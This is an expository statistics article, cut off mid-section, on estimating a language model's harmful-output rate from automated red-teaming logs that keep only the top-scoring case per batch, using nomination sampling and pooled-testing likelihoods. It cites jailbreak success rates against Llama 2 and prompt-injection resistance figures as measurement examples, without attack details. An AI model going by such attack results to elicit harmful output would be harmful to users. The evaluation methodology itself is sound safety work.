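# Estimating a Model's Harmful-Output Rate When Only the Worst Case from Each Batch Is Kept

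## What is kept, what is discarded, and which rate is wanted

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking an AI system to find out whether it will produce harmful output. In automated red-teaming, one language model writes prompts meant to draw harmful answers out of another, and a scoring program grades the answers. This produces far more material than anyone can read, so testers often keep only the worst result from each group of attempts and report the share of kept results that are harmful. That share is a valid measurement, but it differs from the rate at which individual attempts produce harmful output, because the worst of ten attempts is harmful more often than one attempt picked at random.

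Statisticians have dealt with the same situation since 1980, in problems unrelated to AI. They call the design maxima nomination sampling, and they have shown that under certain conditions the kept cases are enough to recover the rate among all cases, including the discarded ones.

### A test run in three steps

The tester first generates a batch of *k* candidates. Each candidate is a test case that somebody could examine for harm, made up of a prompt and the model's response to it. Statisticians call the batch a "set" and the batch size, *k*, the "set size".

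A judge then gives every candidate a harm score, a number used to rank candidates from harmless to most harmful. The judge can be a person, a language model or something much simpler. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines a judge as a rule that takes a prompt and a response and returns 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it did not. Its examples include a program that looks for matching strings of text. This kind of judge labels responses as harmful or harmless rather than ranking them. Many test runs need the score to choose a candidate and the label to count it.

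Last, the tester keeps the candidate with the highest harm score, called the nominated maximum. The other *k* − 1 members of the batch are called the unselected candidates, and the tester usually discards them, often along with their scores.

Chouldechova and colleagues re-examine an attack on Meta's Llama 2 model by Huang and colleagues. For each harmful request, Huang and colleagues sampled 392 responses, 8 under each of 49 settings of the model's text generator. A scoring model picked the top response, and a separate judge decided whether it was harmful. They reported a success rate of 89%, against 31% for a rival method called GCG, and concluded that their own attack was more effective. But they had generated only one response per request for GCG, so the 31% is a rate among single responses, while the 89% is a rate among the top-scoring responses from batches of 392. Suppose a request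 has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer on each attempt. As Chouldechova and colleagues point out, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 392 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. The gap between 89% and 31% might therefore reflect a better attack or just the 391 extra attempts, and we can't tell which from the two percentages alone.

### Where the design comes from

The usual way to estimate a rate is simple random sampling, in which each observation is one random draw from the population. If 6 of 200 draws are harmful, 3% is a sensible estimate of the population's rate, and no correction is necessary. In maxima nomination sampling, each observation is instead the maximum of a batch of independent draws.

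Thomas Willemain proposed the design in a 1980 paper on estimating a population median, where the problem was how a government should pay nursing homes. *Statistical Inference from Partially Nominated Sets* (Akbari Ghamsari, Zamanzade and Asadi, 2021) retells his argument that operators would be reluctant to accept a payment rate based on a sample unless they had some part in choosing it. Willemain therefore let them put forward the residents who cost the most to care for. This biases the sample toward expensive residents, but a statistician who knows how the operators chose can correct for the bias and estimate the cost of a typical resident.

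Willemain also had in mind cases where the historical record contains only extreme values, which makes nomination sampling the only practical option. This second use more closely resembles a red-teaming log from which the software has already deleted everything except the top-scoring case.

*Quantile estimation based on nomination sampling* (Tiwari and Wells, 1989) defines nomination sampling as a scheme in which every observation is the maximum of a random sample from some distribution. Each maximum is recorded with the size of the sample that produced it. The size is easy to overlook, but the method fails without it. A harm score of 7 out of 10 suggests a higher rate of harmful output if it is the worst of 3 responses than if it is the worst of 300.

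Most later uses aim to save money where ranking a few units by eye or from records is cheap but measuring even one properly is expensive. Akbari Ghamsari and colleagues work through the case of osteoporosis. Measuring bone mineral density exactly requires an expert to process images by hand and a special X-ray machine, which is expensive and scarce in developing countries. But a doctor can look through the files of five patients and guess which one has the weakest bones. A study can therefore draw *n* groups of patients at random, have a doctor pick the patient in each group who seems to have the weakest bones, and measure only that patient. The doctor picks the minimum because low density is the danger, and the mathematics is the mirror image of the maximum case. Akbari Ghamsari and colleagues advise small groups, such as 2 to 10 patients, because ranking gets harder as groups grow. With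 a variant that also records ties, they found that a study sometimes needs only a third as many measurements as simple random sampling for the same precision.

Other fields also keep only the largest value from each set. Jafari Jozani and Wang (2026), in *Fractionally Supervised Classification with Maxima Nominated Samples*, list medical screening, where an unusually large biomarker value may point to a rare disease; pollution monitoring, where the highest contaminant reading at a site or in a period is the most informative; and reliability testing, where the part under the greatest load in a production batch shows most about a rare high-risk condition. In each field the cases of interest are rare and have high values, so keeping maxima puts more of them in the sample. Nourmohammadi, Jafari Jozani and Johnson (2015), in *Parametric Inference for Proportional (Reverse) Hazard Rate Models with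 Nomination Sampling*, add measurements that destroy the item, and they try their estimators on data about mercury in fish. They also note that simple random sampling is the special case in which every set has size one. This provides a check on any formula for nominated data, which should reduce to the ordinary formula when *k* = 1.

Red-teaming fits this tradition only in part. If a fast scoring model ranks the batch and a human expert reads only the top case, the tester avoids most of the expert review, which is the same kind of saving as in the osteoporosis clinic. If the same automated judge has already labeled all *k* candidates and the software then deletes *k* − 1 of the labels, the tester saves only storage and has to estimate a rate that could have been calculated directly from the full set of labels.

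### Four quantities that pass for one another

Testers use "failure rate" and "attack success rate" for at least four different things.

The candidate failure rate, *p*, is the probability that a randomly drawn candidate is harmful. It measures how often the model fails on a given kind of material when nobody selects the cases, so it depends on where the candidates come from. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, OpenAI randomly sampled past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow such use, had the new model rewrite the final answer in each, and estimated that about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns would violate its harassment policy. That is a candidate failure rate for roughly ordinary traffic. In the same document, OpenAI reports scores on a benchmark it built from cases its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error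 rates there do not represent average production traffic. Correcting for nomination does not remove this difference, because the correction only estimates the rate among the candidates that the generator produced. If the generator was an attack program, *p* is the failure rate under that program, not in public use.

The batch failure rate, *q*, is the probability that a batch contains at least one harmful candidate. It is useful to someone worried about an attacker who has *k* tries and needs to succeed only once. It depends on *k* as well as on the model, so a tester can raise it by making the batches bigger. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a measure of this type for conversations in which an attacker adapts to the model's answers. The attacker gets *n* attempts, and the model passes only if it avoids unsafe assistance in all of them. For attacks that hide malicious instructions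 in material the model will read, OpenAI instead reports an average per query, with the model resisting 99.79% of the time. This average can't be compared directly with the first measure, because it doesn't give the chance of at least one failure over many attempts.

The per-request failure probability, *θ*, is the probability that an output sampled for a given request is harmful. It can lie between 0 and 1 because language models normally pick their words with some randomness, so the same prompt can bring a refusal nine times and a harmful answer the tenth. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the probability that a query produces a given behavior its elicitation probability, and found that it is above zero but below 1% for many queries that look safe. *θ* is the rate to use when judging whether a particular prompt is dangerous. The candidate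 failure rate, *p*, is the average of *θ* over all the requests that the generator might produce, so it doesn't show how *θ* varies between them. With 1,000 equally likely requests, *p* is 1% if ten always produce harm and the rest never do, and also if every request produces harm one time in a hundred. The developer has ten prompts to fix in the first case and a slight weakness across all 1,000 in the second.

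Jones and colleagues define worst-query risk as the largest *θ* among *n* requests. It measures how dangerous the most effective prompt is likely to be when users send, say, 100,000 requests. In the example just given, the worst-query risk over all 1,000 requests is 100% in the first situation and 1% in the second, although *p* is identical, so it cannot be determined from *p* alone. Jones and colleagues distinguish it from aggregate risk, the probability that at least one of *n* requests produces harm when the model answers each request once. Aggregate risk is similar to *q*, but with *n* requests from users in place of a batch of *k* candidates.

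### Two hundred batches of ten

Suppose a tester generates 200 batches of 10 candidates, all drawn independently from one unchanging generator. A judge scores the candidates, and the tester keeps the one rated most harmful in each batch and deletes the other 1,800. The judge labels 38 of the 200 kept candidates harmful. Suppose also, for now, that each kept candidate is the most harmful in its batch and that its label is correct.

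The worst candidate was harmful in 38 of the 200 batches, or 19%. This is a reasonable estimate of *q*, since a batch contains a harmful candidate exactly when its worst candidate is harmful, but it can overstate the rate among individual candidates. In the other 162 batches, all ten candidates must be harmless, which accounts for 1,620 of the 2,000 candidates. In each of the 38 batches, one candidate is known to be harmful, and the tester knows only that the other nine scored no higher. The number of harmful candidates is therefore between 38 and 380, or between 1.9% and 19% of the total. The rate reaches 19% only if all ten candidates are harmful in each of the 38 batches, which would be expected if they were copies of the same test case but not if they were independent draws.

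If *p* really were 19%, a batch of ten would contain no harmful outputs with probability 0.81¹⁰, or about 12%. The tester should then have found about 176 harmful maxima instead of 38, so the true *p* must be much lower.

The likelihood makes the correction possible. It is the probability of the observed data as a function of the unknown quantity being estimated. If the tester had drawn 200 candidates by simple random sampling and found 38 harmful, the likelihood would be proportional to *p*³⁸(1 − *p*)¹⁶², which is largest at *p* = 0.19. Anyone who reports 19% as the candidate failure rate is applying this formula to data that were not sampled this way. Jafari Jozani and Wang warn that treating nominated observations as random draws can distort the estimates, because each maximum also carries indirect information about the unmeasured members of its set.

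How nomination changes the likelihood, and what that implies for *p*, is a mathematical question with a definite answer. It is less clear whether we can use that answer to infer anything about the unselected candidates in automated red-teaming. The 200 batches above came from a fixed generator and a faultless judge. In practice, judges make mistakes, batches often consist of repeated attempts at one request, and many attack programs change what they generate next based on what has just worked.

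## How keeping the maximum changes the likelihood

The 200 batches above had yes-or-no labels. A harm score holds more information, and the mathematics is easiest to follow when the score is continuous, so that no two candidates tie.

Pick any score *t*, and let *F*(*t*) be the probability that a random candidate scores *t* or less. Statisticians call *F* the distribution function of the candidates. The highest score in a batch is *t* or less only if all *k* members score *t* or less. If the draws are independent, the probability of this is *F*(*t*) multiplied by itself *k* times. Writing *G* for the distribution function of the maxima gives

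*G*(*t*) = *F*(*t*)^*k*

If each batch has five candidates and 10% of all candidates exceed a given score, then *F* = 0.9 at that score. The whole batch stays at or below the score with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so about 41% of the kept cases exceed it. Collecting more batches doesn't close the gap between 10% and 41%, because the observed share converges to 41%.

The likelihood of an exact score requires a density, which measures how thickly scores cluster around a point. The density of the candidates, *f*(*t*), is the slope of *F*. The density of the maxima is likewise the slope of *G*, and the chain rule gives

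*g*(*t*) = *k* · *f*(*t*) · *F*(*t*)^(*k* − 1)

The factor *f*(*t*) is the density of one candidate's score at *t*, and it is multiplied by *k* because any of the *k* candidates could be the one with that score. The last factor is the probability that the other *k* − 1 candidates all scored no higher. The kept data reflect the unselected candidates only through this factor. When *k* = 1, it equals 1 and the expression reduces to the ordinary density *f*(*t*).

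Dividing *g* by *f* shows how much nomination distorts the sample at each score. With batches of five, the very highest scores are five times as common among the kept cases as among the candidates. Scores near the candidates' median are about a third as common, and scores near the 10th percentile are 2,000 times rarer.

For independent batches of equal size, Jafari Jozani and Wang write the likelihood as the product of these densities. Nourmohammadi and colleagues give a logarithmic form that allows for different batch sizes. If batch *i* has size *k*ᵢ and its kept case scores *x*ᵢ, the log-likelihood is the sum over batches of

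log *k*ᵢ + log *f*(*x*ᵢ) + (*k*ᵢ − 1) · log *F*(*x*ᵢ)

The first term doesn't involve the unknown distribution, so it has no effect on the estimate. The second is the entire log-likelihood under simple random sampling. The third corrects for keeping only the maximum, and its weight grows with batch size, from 2 for a batch of 3 to 299 for a batch of 300.

### Recovering the candidates' distribution

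Since *G* is the *k*th power of *F*, the candidates' distribution is the *k*th root of the maxima's:

*F*(*t*) = *G*(*t*)^(1/*k*)

The tester can estimate *G*(*t*) as the share of kept cases that score *t* or less, then take the *k*th root. With *k* = 5, the median kept case has *G* = 0.5. The fifth root of 0.5 is 0.87, so a case that looks typical in the log is worse than 87% of the outputs the generator produced. With batches of 392, it would be worse than 99.8% of them.

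If each batch has *k* candidates, a score at quantile *u* of the candidates is at quantile *u*^*k* of the maxima. To find the candidates' median from batches of five, the tester must look at the 3rd percentile of the maxima (0.5⁵ = 0.031), which is around the seventh-lowest kept score in a log of 200 batches.

A single root is not enough when batch sizes differ, as they will if a program discards duplicates or some attempts time out. Boyles and Samaniego solved this problem in *Estimating a Distribution Function Based on Nomination Sampling* (1986) and applied their method to flood data from the River Nidd. Their nonparametric estimator finds the *F* that makes the observed maxima most probable, without assuming that *F* has a particular shape.

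To derive it, sort the kept scores from lowest to highest, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, and let *k*ⱼ be the size of the batch that produced *x*ⱼ. Let *S*ⱼ be the total size of the first *j* batches. Every member of those batches scored *x*ⱼ or less, so *S*ⱼ counts the candidates that must lie at or below *x*ⱼ. The best-fitting *F* is a staircase that rises only at the kept scores. If its height at *x*ⱼ is *F*ⱼ, the probability that batch *j* has its maximum exactly there is

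*F*ⱼ^(*k*ⱼ) − *F*ⱼ₋₁^(*k*ⱼ)

Now write *r*ⱼ for the ratio *F*ⱼ₋₁/*F*ⱼ. The product of these probabilities over all batches rearranges into one separate factor for each step of the staircase:

*r*ⱼ^(*S*ⱼ₋₁) · (1 − *r*ⱼ^(*k*ⱼ))

Each factor is largest when *r*ⱼ^(*k*ⱼ) = *S*ⱼ₋₁/*S*ⱼ. The top step has height 1, and multiplying the ratios downward from there gives the height at any kept score:

*F̂*(*x*ᵢ) = product over all *j* > *i* of (*S*ⱼ₋₁/*S*ⱼ)^(1/*k*ⱼ)

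If every batch has the same size, the fractions cancel and leave (*i*/*n*)^(1/*k*), which is again the simple root of the observed share. *On continuous distribution functions, minimax and best invariant estimators, and integrated balanced loss functions* (Jafari Jozani, Leblanc and Marchand, 2013) gives this form for Boyles and Samaniego's estimator.

Four invented batches show the arithmetic:

| Kept score | Batch size | Candidates at or below (*S*) | Estimated *F* | Estimated share of candidates scoring higher |
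|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 | 2 | 0.73 | 27% |
| 5.0 | 10 | 12 | 0.88 | 12% |
| 6.4 | 3 | 15 | 0.94 | 6% |
| 8.2 | 5 | 20 | 1.00 | 0% |

Half of the kept cases score above 5.0, but an estimated 12% of the candidates do. This is plausible because at least two of the 20 candidates scored that high and at least 12 did not. The last row shows 0% only because the staircase estimate stops at the highest score seen, so predicting larger maxima requires a further assumption about the tail.

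Tiwari and Wells extended Boyles and Samaniego's method to quantiles, the scores that given shares of candidates stay below. The estimated 90th percentile is the lowest kept score at which *F̂* reaches 0.9, here 6.4. Tiwari and Wells also studied whether such estimates converge to the true quantiles as batches accumulate, and how they vary in large samples. Their results generalize Willemain's earlier work on the median.

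A quantile estimate also needs a margin of error. *Statistical inference with randomized nomination sampling* (Nourmohammadi, 2014) constructs confidence intervals for quantiles without assuming a shape for *F*. When all batches are the same size, one can build such an interval by counting. With five candidates per batch, each maximum falls at or below the candidates' 95th percentile with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77%, whatever the distribution. In 200 batches, the number of maxima at or below that percentile is therefore binomial with a mean of about 155, and the 143rd and 167th lowest kept scores enclose the true 95th percentile with roughly 95% confidence.

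### Where the design gains and loses precision

In the four-batch example, the staircase starts at 0.73, so the estimated 10th percentile, median and 70th percentile are all 3.1. More data would lower that first step very slowly, to 0.63 with ten batches of five and 0.35 with 200 such batches.

Jafari Jozani, Leblanc and Marchand compared the maximum-likelihood estimator with two alternatives that minimize different measures of average squared error. In a simulated sample of ten maxima from batches of five, all three followed the upper tail of the true distribution well but disagreed in the lower tail. Their formulas give estimates of *F* of 0.98, 0.96 and 0.96 just below the highest of the ten maxima. Below the lowest maximum, where the result depends almost entirely on the choice of estimator, the estimates are 0, 0.30 and 0.56.

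Jafari Jozani and colleagues also analyzed 14 maxima of bilirubin, the pigment that causes jaundice, from a study of newborns in intensive care in Jordan. The design suited this study because a blood test takes about 30 minutes, but doctors can rank a few babies by skin color. The original study's goals both concerned the upper tail. They were to estimate the 95th percentile of bilirubin and the share of babies below 17.65 mg/dl, the level that doctors did not want a baby to exceed.

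The size of the gain follows from a short calculation. With *n* kept cases, the observed share at or below *t* has variance *G*(1 − *G*)/*n*, as any sample proportion does. Taking the *k*th root stretches or shrinks small errors by the slope of the root function, which is *G*^(1/*k* − 1)/*k*. Multiplying the variance by the square of that slope gives the large-sample variance of the estimate of *F*:

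*G*^(2/*k* − 1) · (1 − *G*) / (*n* · *k*²)

For *n* candidates drawn by simple random sampling, the variance is *F*(1 − *F*)/*n*. Dividing this by the variance under nomination gives the relative efficiency of nomination, which is the number of randomly drawn candidates needed to match the precision of one kept case. It simplifies to *k*² · *F*^(*k* − 1) · (1 − *F*)/(1 − *F*^*k*). The table gives its value for batches of five and compares it with keeping the scores of all five candidates.

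| Candidate quantile (*F*) | Same score among the maxima (*G*) | Efficiency against *n* random candidates | Precision as a share of keeping all 5*n* scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.00001 | 0.002 | 0.05% |
| 0.50 | 0.031 | 0.81 | 16% |
| 0.75 | 0.24 | 2.6 | 52% |
| 0.90 | 0.59 | 4.0 | 80% |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 4.5 | 90% |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 4.9 | 98% |

At the 95th percentile, one kept case gives as much information as 4.5 random ones. In a test with 200 kept cases, the standard error of the estimated share is about 0.7 percentage points, compared with about 1.5 for 200 random cases. At the median, keeping the maximum is somewhat less precise than random sampling, and the two designs are equally precise near the 54th percentile. At the 10th percentile, the formula gives a standard error of 45 percentage points, which is too large for the estimate to be useful. A tester would need about 100,000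 batches to expect one maximum that low.

The last column matters when a program has already scored every candidate. In that case, keeping only the highest score from each batch of five never improves precision. But precision at the 95th percentile falls by only a tenth, so the maxima are still a good record of the harmful tail.

Simulations by Akbari Ghamsari and colleagues support the pattern, although their samples are minima, so the gains appear in the lower tail. Ties reduce these gains. When ties were least common, the best efficiency was roughly 2.5 for groups of three and 3 for groups of five, and it fell below one past the median. The pattern barely changed between samples of 30 and samples of 600, so the advantage doesn't depend on a very large log. *Using ranked set sampling with extreme ranks in estimating the population proportion* (Zamanzade and Mahdizadeh, 2020) also reports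 substantial gains over simple random sampling for yes-or-no data, though these depend on the true proportion.

Larger batches are better for studying harm only up to a point. For estimating the 95th percentile, a kept case is most informative when batches contain around 31 candidates, where it is worth about 13 random cases. At 100 candidates it is worth about 3, and at 200 less than a tenth of one. In batches that large, nearly every maximum lies far above the 95th percentile, so the log contains very little information about where that percentile is. A tester who wants to estimate how often a model produces moderately harmful output should therefore avoid very large batches, even if the scoring is perfect.

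Assuming a shape for the whole distribution can give precise-looking estimates for the lower half as well. Nourmohammadi and colleagues work through the exponential distribution, in which the mean determines the median and every other quantile. For maxima from batches of five, their estimator of the mean is about 3.6 times as efficient as the usual one from random draws. The resulting estimates for ordinary outputs depend on the exponential assumption, which the kept cases can hardly test because they contain so few low scores. Unless the tester has good reason to trust the assumed shape, nominated data are suited to questions about the harmful tail but cannot describe the model's ordinary outputs.

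### What the formulas assume

The step from *F* to *F*^*k* requires independent draws. If the generator produced five copies of one test case, the maximum would be that case, and *G* would equal *F*. Taking a fifth root would then give an estimate of 2.1% when the true share above some score is 10%. Partial copying causes a smaller error in the same direction, making the model look safer than it is.

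All the draws must also come from one population, because the likelihood uses the same *F* in every term. If the generator changes between batches, the draws come from different distributions, and the root of *G* is generally not the average of those distributions.

The ranking must also be correct, because the factor *F*^(*k* − 1) applies only if no discarded candidate outscored the kept one. If the judge picked at random from each batch, the kept case would be a random draw, and taking the fifth root would again wrongly turn 10% into 2.1%. For rankings that are imperfect but better than chance, Akbari Ghamsari and colleagues found that nomination still performs better in the targeted tail, but over a narrower range of quantiles.

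Finally, the tester must know *k*. If the batches held 5 outputs but the tester enters 10, the estimate falls from that same 10% to 5.1%. If sizes vary and the log omits them, *G* becomes an average of different powers of *F*, and the tester has to know at least how often each size occurred. Nourmohammadi and colleagues treat such data as incomplete, and note that conditioning on the recorded sizes gives more efficient estimates. The tester cannot work out a missing *k* from the kept scores. For example, the maxima of five scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 have the distribution function *t*⁵, but so do single draws from a more harmful population with that distribution function, and no amount of data would distinguish the two cases.

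## Harmful or harmless: recovering the failure rate from batches

If the judge only labels each candidate harmful or harmless, the tester needs to know the distribution *F* at just one point. Suppose "harmless" means any score at or below some threshold. At that threshold, *F* equals 1 − *p*, the probability that a candidate is harmless.

Call a batch clean if all *k* candidates in it are harmless. By the rule *G* = *F*^*k*, this happens with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the batch failure rate is

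*q* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If *x* out of *n* equal-sized batches fail, the likelihood of *p* is proportional to

[1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*]^*x* · (1 − *p*)^(*k*(*n* − *x*))

This is the ordinary likelihood for a proportion, with *q* in place of *p*, so it is largest when *q* equals the observed share of failing batches, *q̂* = *x*/*n*. Each value of *q* corresponds to exactly one value of *p*, so the most likely *p* is

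*p̂* = 1 − (1 − *q̂*)^(1/*k*)

The ranking can be less precise with labels than with scores. The judge only has to rank a harmful candidate first whenever the batch contains one, even if it isn't the worst.

When batch sizes differ, each failing batch contributes a factor 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*ᵢ to the likelihood, and each clean batch contributes (1 − *p*)^*k*ᵢ. No simple formula gives the maximum, but a computer can find it by solving an equation that Biggerstaff and Hepworth (2026), in *Confidence Intervals for a Proportion Estimated From Pooled Samples*, derive for disease testing. In the notation used here, it is

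sum over failing batches of *k*ᵢ / (1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*ᵢ) = total number of candidates

Multiplying both sides by *p* makes the equation easier to interpret. The left side is then the expected number of harmful candidates in the failing batches, given that each contains at least one, and the right side is *p* times the number of candidates. The estimate is the value of *p* that makes the two sides equal.

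When batch sizes vary, using the average size gives an estimate of *p* that is slightly too low. If half the batches held 5 candidates and half held 15, a 19% batch failure rate would imply a *p* of 2.14%, but using the average of 10 would give 2.09%.

### The same mathematics in blood tests

This likelihood is the one used in group testing, where a laboratory mixes samples from several people and tests the mixture once. *The Detection of Defective Members of Large Populations* (Dorfman, 1943) introduced the method as a way to screen American military recruits for syphilis. If the laboratory pools blood from five men, a negative result clears all five with one test, and after a positive result the laboratory retests each man. Dorfman gives the probability of a positive pool as 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the prevalence and *n* is the number of men in the pool. At a prevalence of 1%, pools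 of 11 reduce the number of tests by 80%.

Dorfman wanted to find every infected man, and methods for estimating how common an infection is came later. Ebert, Brlansky and Rogers (2010), in *Reexamining the Pooled Sampling Approach for Estimating Prevalence of Infected Insect Vectors*, credit three papers with proposing this use of pooling: Gibbs and Gower (1960), Chiang and Reeves (1962) and Thompson (1962). Entomologists then used it extensively, because they can trap thousands of insects but cannot afford to test each one. In Biggerstaff and Hepworth's example, researchers tested 2,421 mosquitoes for yellow fever virus in 23 pools of between 80 and 152 insects. Six pools, or 26%, were positive, but the estimated infection rate was only 2.9 per 1,000 mosquitoes.

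A pool is positive if at least one member is infected, just as a nominated maximum is harmful if at least one candidate in the batch is harmful. The pooled reading can also behave like a maximum. Because the amount of virus varies enormously between infected people, Brault, Mallein and Rupprecht (2021), in *Group testing as a strategy for COVID-19 epidemiological monitoring and community surveillance*, expect the reading to reflect the person with the most virus, apart from a known shift due to dilution. Dilution can also hide a weak infection. The closest equivalent in red-teaming is a judge that ranks a harmless candidate above a harmful one.

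### Solving the example

In the running example, 38 of 200 batches of ten failed, so *q̂* is 0.19 and

*p̂* = 1 − 0.81^(1/10) = 0.0209

The estimated candidate failure rate is about 2.1%, roughly a ninth of the 19% seen among the kept cases.

The observed share of failing batches has a standard error of √(0.19 × 0.81/200), or 2.8 percentage points. Near *q* = 0.19, a one-point change in *q* changes *p* by 0.12 points, so the standard error of *p̂* is about 0.34 points.

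If the tester had labeled 200 candidates chosen at random, the standard error would have been about 1.0 point. Labeling all 2,000 candidates would have reduced it to about 0.32 points. Labeling the 200 nominated maxima gives nearly the same precision as labeling all 2,000 candidates, and matching it would take about 1,800 random labels.

This works because harm is rare. In each of the 162 clean batches, a single label shows that all ten candidates are harmless, which covers 1,620 candidates. At a rate of 2.1%, few of the unlabeled candidates in the 38 failing batches will be harmful. We should expect about 42 harmful candidates in all 2,000, and the tester has already seen 38 of them. Labeling the other 1,800 candidates would mainly show whether the number still unseen is four, or perhaps two or seven.

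The advantage shrinks as harm becomes more common. If *p* were 20%, a kept label from a batch of ten would be worth about three random labels instead of nine. If *p* were 50%, it would be worth about a tenth of a random label. The advantage also depends on ranking the outputs in each batch correctly.

### Bias and margins of error

Over many repeated tests, the estimate would on average be slightly above the true rate, because chance errors in the two directions don't cancel. Ten more failing batches would have raised *p̂* by 0.62 points, but ten fewer would have lowered it by only 0.59.

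When the number of batches is fixed in advance, no formula removes this bias completely. The average of any estimator is then a polynomial in *q*, but for *k* above 1, *p* is not a polynomial in *q*, so the two cannot be equal at every value of *q*. *Sequential estimation in the group testing problem* (2016) shows that unbiased estimation is possible if the tester continues until a chosen number of groups have tested negative.

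A simple correction removes most of the bias anyway. Burrows (1987), in *Improved Estimation of Pathogen Transmission Rates by Group Testing*, was concerned with insects that carry plant diseases. An experimenter puts *k* insects on each of *n* healthy plants and counts the plants that stay healthy. If *h* is the number of clean batches, Burrows's estimate is

1 − [(2*kh* + *k* − 1) / (2*kn* + *k* − 1)]^(1/*k*)

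In the running example, this changes the estimate from 2.085% to 2.080%, which makes no practical difference. The correction matters more in small tests. In the cases Burrows examined, with 10 to 200 plants and up to 50 insects on each, the corrected estimate had less bias and variance than the uncorrected one whenever *k* was above 1. Biggerstaff and Hepworth describe a more general correction that also works for unequal groups.

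For a margin of error, one can calculate a confidence interval for *q* and convert both ends to *p*. Biggerstaff and Hepworth show that, with pools of equal size, a standard method does this using the Wilson interval, which stays reliable when the proportion is small. For 38 failures in 200, the 95% Wilson interval for *q* runs from 14.2% to 25.0%, which converts to 1.5% to 2.8% for *p*. Biggerstaff and Hepworth found that adding and subtracting a multiple of the standard error performed worse, and they prefer a version of the Wilson method that also corrects for skewness.

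The reliability of these intervals depends more on the number of batches than on the number of candidates. Biggerstaff and Hepworth compared two ways of dividing 1,000 individuals into pools. The actual coverage of a nominal 95% interval was typically within 0.15 percentage points of 95% with 144 mostly small pools, but was typically off by 1.1 points with ten pools of 100.

### When no batch fails

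If all 200 kept cases are harmless, the estimate of *p* is zero, and the formula for its standard error also gives zero. Neither is a reasonable summary of the evidence, and an upper bound on *p* is more useful, because the test could easily have missed a rare failure.

If every batch is clean, all *nk* candidates are harmless. This has probability (1 − *p*)^(*nk*), and the 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that probability falls to 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is approximately

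3 / (*nk*)

For 200 batches of ten, it is 3/2,000, or 0.15%. A tester who treated the maxima as 200 random draws would calculate 3/200, or 1.5%.

The bound is ten times tighter because it counts as harmless 1,800 candidates whose labels nobody kept. This is justified only if the judge ranks a harmful candidate first whenever one is present and then labels it correctly. If the judge never recognizes some type of harm, 200 clean batches are no evidence that this type is rare.

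The draws must also be independent. With ten copies of one test case in each batch, the correct bound would be 1.5%.

Even if all these conditions hold, a clean test doesn't mean the true rate is far below the bound. If one candidate in 1,000 were harmful, the tester would still have about a 14% chance of seeing 200 clean batches.

### The best batch size

Bigger batches make better use of each label until so many fail that the results no longer distinguish one failure rate from another. To find the best size for a fixed number of labels, write *u* for the probability that a batch is clean, so that *u* = (1 − *p*)^*k*. The large-sample variance of *p̂* is the one already derived for the estimate of *F*, which in this notation becomes

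(1 − *p*)² · (1 − *u*) / (*n* · *k*² · *u*)

Since *k* equals log *u* / log(1 − *p*), we can replace it and keep only the part that depends on *u*:

(1 − *u*) / (*u* · (log *u*)²)

Setting the derivative to zero gives log *u* = 2(*u* − 1). The solution is *u* = 0.203, so about 80% of batches fail at the best batch size. That size is *k* = 1.59 / (−log(1 − *p*)), or about 1.59/*p* when harm is rare. Burrows reached the same limit for very large experiments, but found that smaller groups of about 1.44/*p* worked best with the corrected estimate and 20 to 200 plants.

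A test should aim for about 80% of batches to fail, because *p̂* is most precise at that rate. Its precision depends on how strongly *q* responds to a small change in *p* and on how much the observed share of failing batches varies by chance. The response is strongest when about 63% of batches fail. Chance variation is greatest at 50% and shrinks above that, so the estimate keeps improving past 63% until about 80% of batches fail.

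Brault and colleagues calculated how many tests a laboratory would need to measure a prevalence of 3% to within 0.2 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The table gives their figures for tests without errors, together with the share of pools that would be positive.

| Pool size | Pools that test positive | Tests needed | People sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 29,100 | 29,100 |
| 10 | 26% | 3,350 | 33,500 |
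| 20 | 46% | 1,973 | 39,460 |
| 30 | 60% | 1,561 | 46,830 |
| 50 | 78% | 1,349 | 67,450 |
| 100 | 95% | 1,884 | 188,400 |
| 200 | 99.8% | 10,378 | 2,075,600 |

For a red-team, "tests" are labels on kept cases and "people" are generated candidates. Of the sizes shown, pools of 50 need the fewest tests, but pools of 30 need only 16% more tests and far fewer people. The best size therefore depends on the relative cost of generating and labeling. In the running example, batches of 76 would cut the standard error from 0.34 points to 0.18 with the same 200 labels, but the tester would have to generate about 15,000 candidates instead of 2,000.

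The best batch size depends on *p*, which the tester doesn't yet know. Making batches too large is a more serious mistake than making them too small, so it is safer to choose the size using the highest plausible rate. Suppose *p* might be anywhere from 1% to 5%. Batches of 32 are close to ideal for 5%, where each kept label is worth about 13 random ones. If *p* is 1%, each is still worth 27. Batches of 159 would be ideal for 1%, with each label worth about 65. But if *p* is really 5%, there is a 94% chance that all 200 of these larger batches fail, which makes it impossible to estimate *p* with any precision. Ebert and colleagues recommend using more than 20 pools, each with fewer than 100 members.

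When every batch fails, *p̂* is 100%, whatever the true rate. Burrows calculated that with 25 plants, 35 insects on each, and a true transmission rate of 10%, every plant becomes infected in about 53% of experiments. The formula gives 100% in those cases, and the uncorrected estimate averages 57% across all experiments.

Burrows's corrected estimate has an average error of less than one point in the same setting, but this is partly luck. If all 25 plants become infected, the corrected formula gives 10.7%. That figure depends only on the number of plants and insects, so it would be the same even if the true rate were 50%.

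*Estimating viral prevalence with data fusion for adaptive two‐phase pooled sampling* makes the same point with pools of ten. At a prevalence of 50%, 99.9% of pools test positive, so the results would look almost the same at any higher rate. Testing many batches helps only a little. If 200 out of 200 batches of ten failed, the tester could conclude with 95% confidence that *p* was above about 34%, but not how far above.

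### From an estimate to a pass-or-fail rule

A developer often has to decide whether a model is good enough to release, and an estimate alone doesn't settle that. Factories use acceptance sampling to make a similar decision about incoming shipments of parts. An inspector checks a sample from the shipment and accepts the shipment if the sample contains at most *c* defective parts, where *c* is called the acceptance number.

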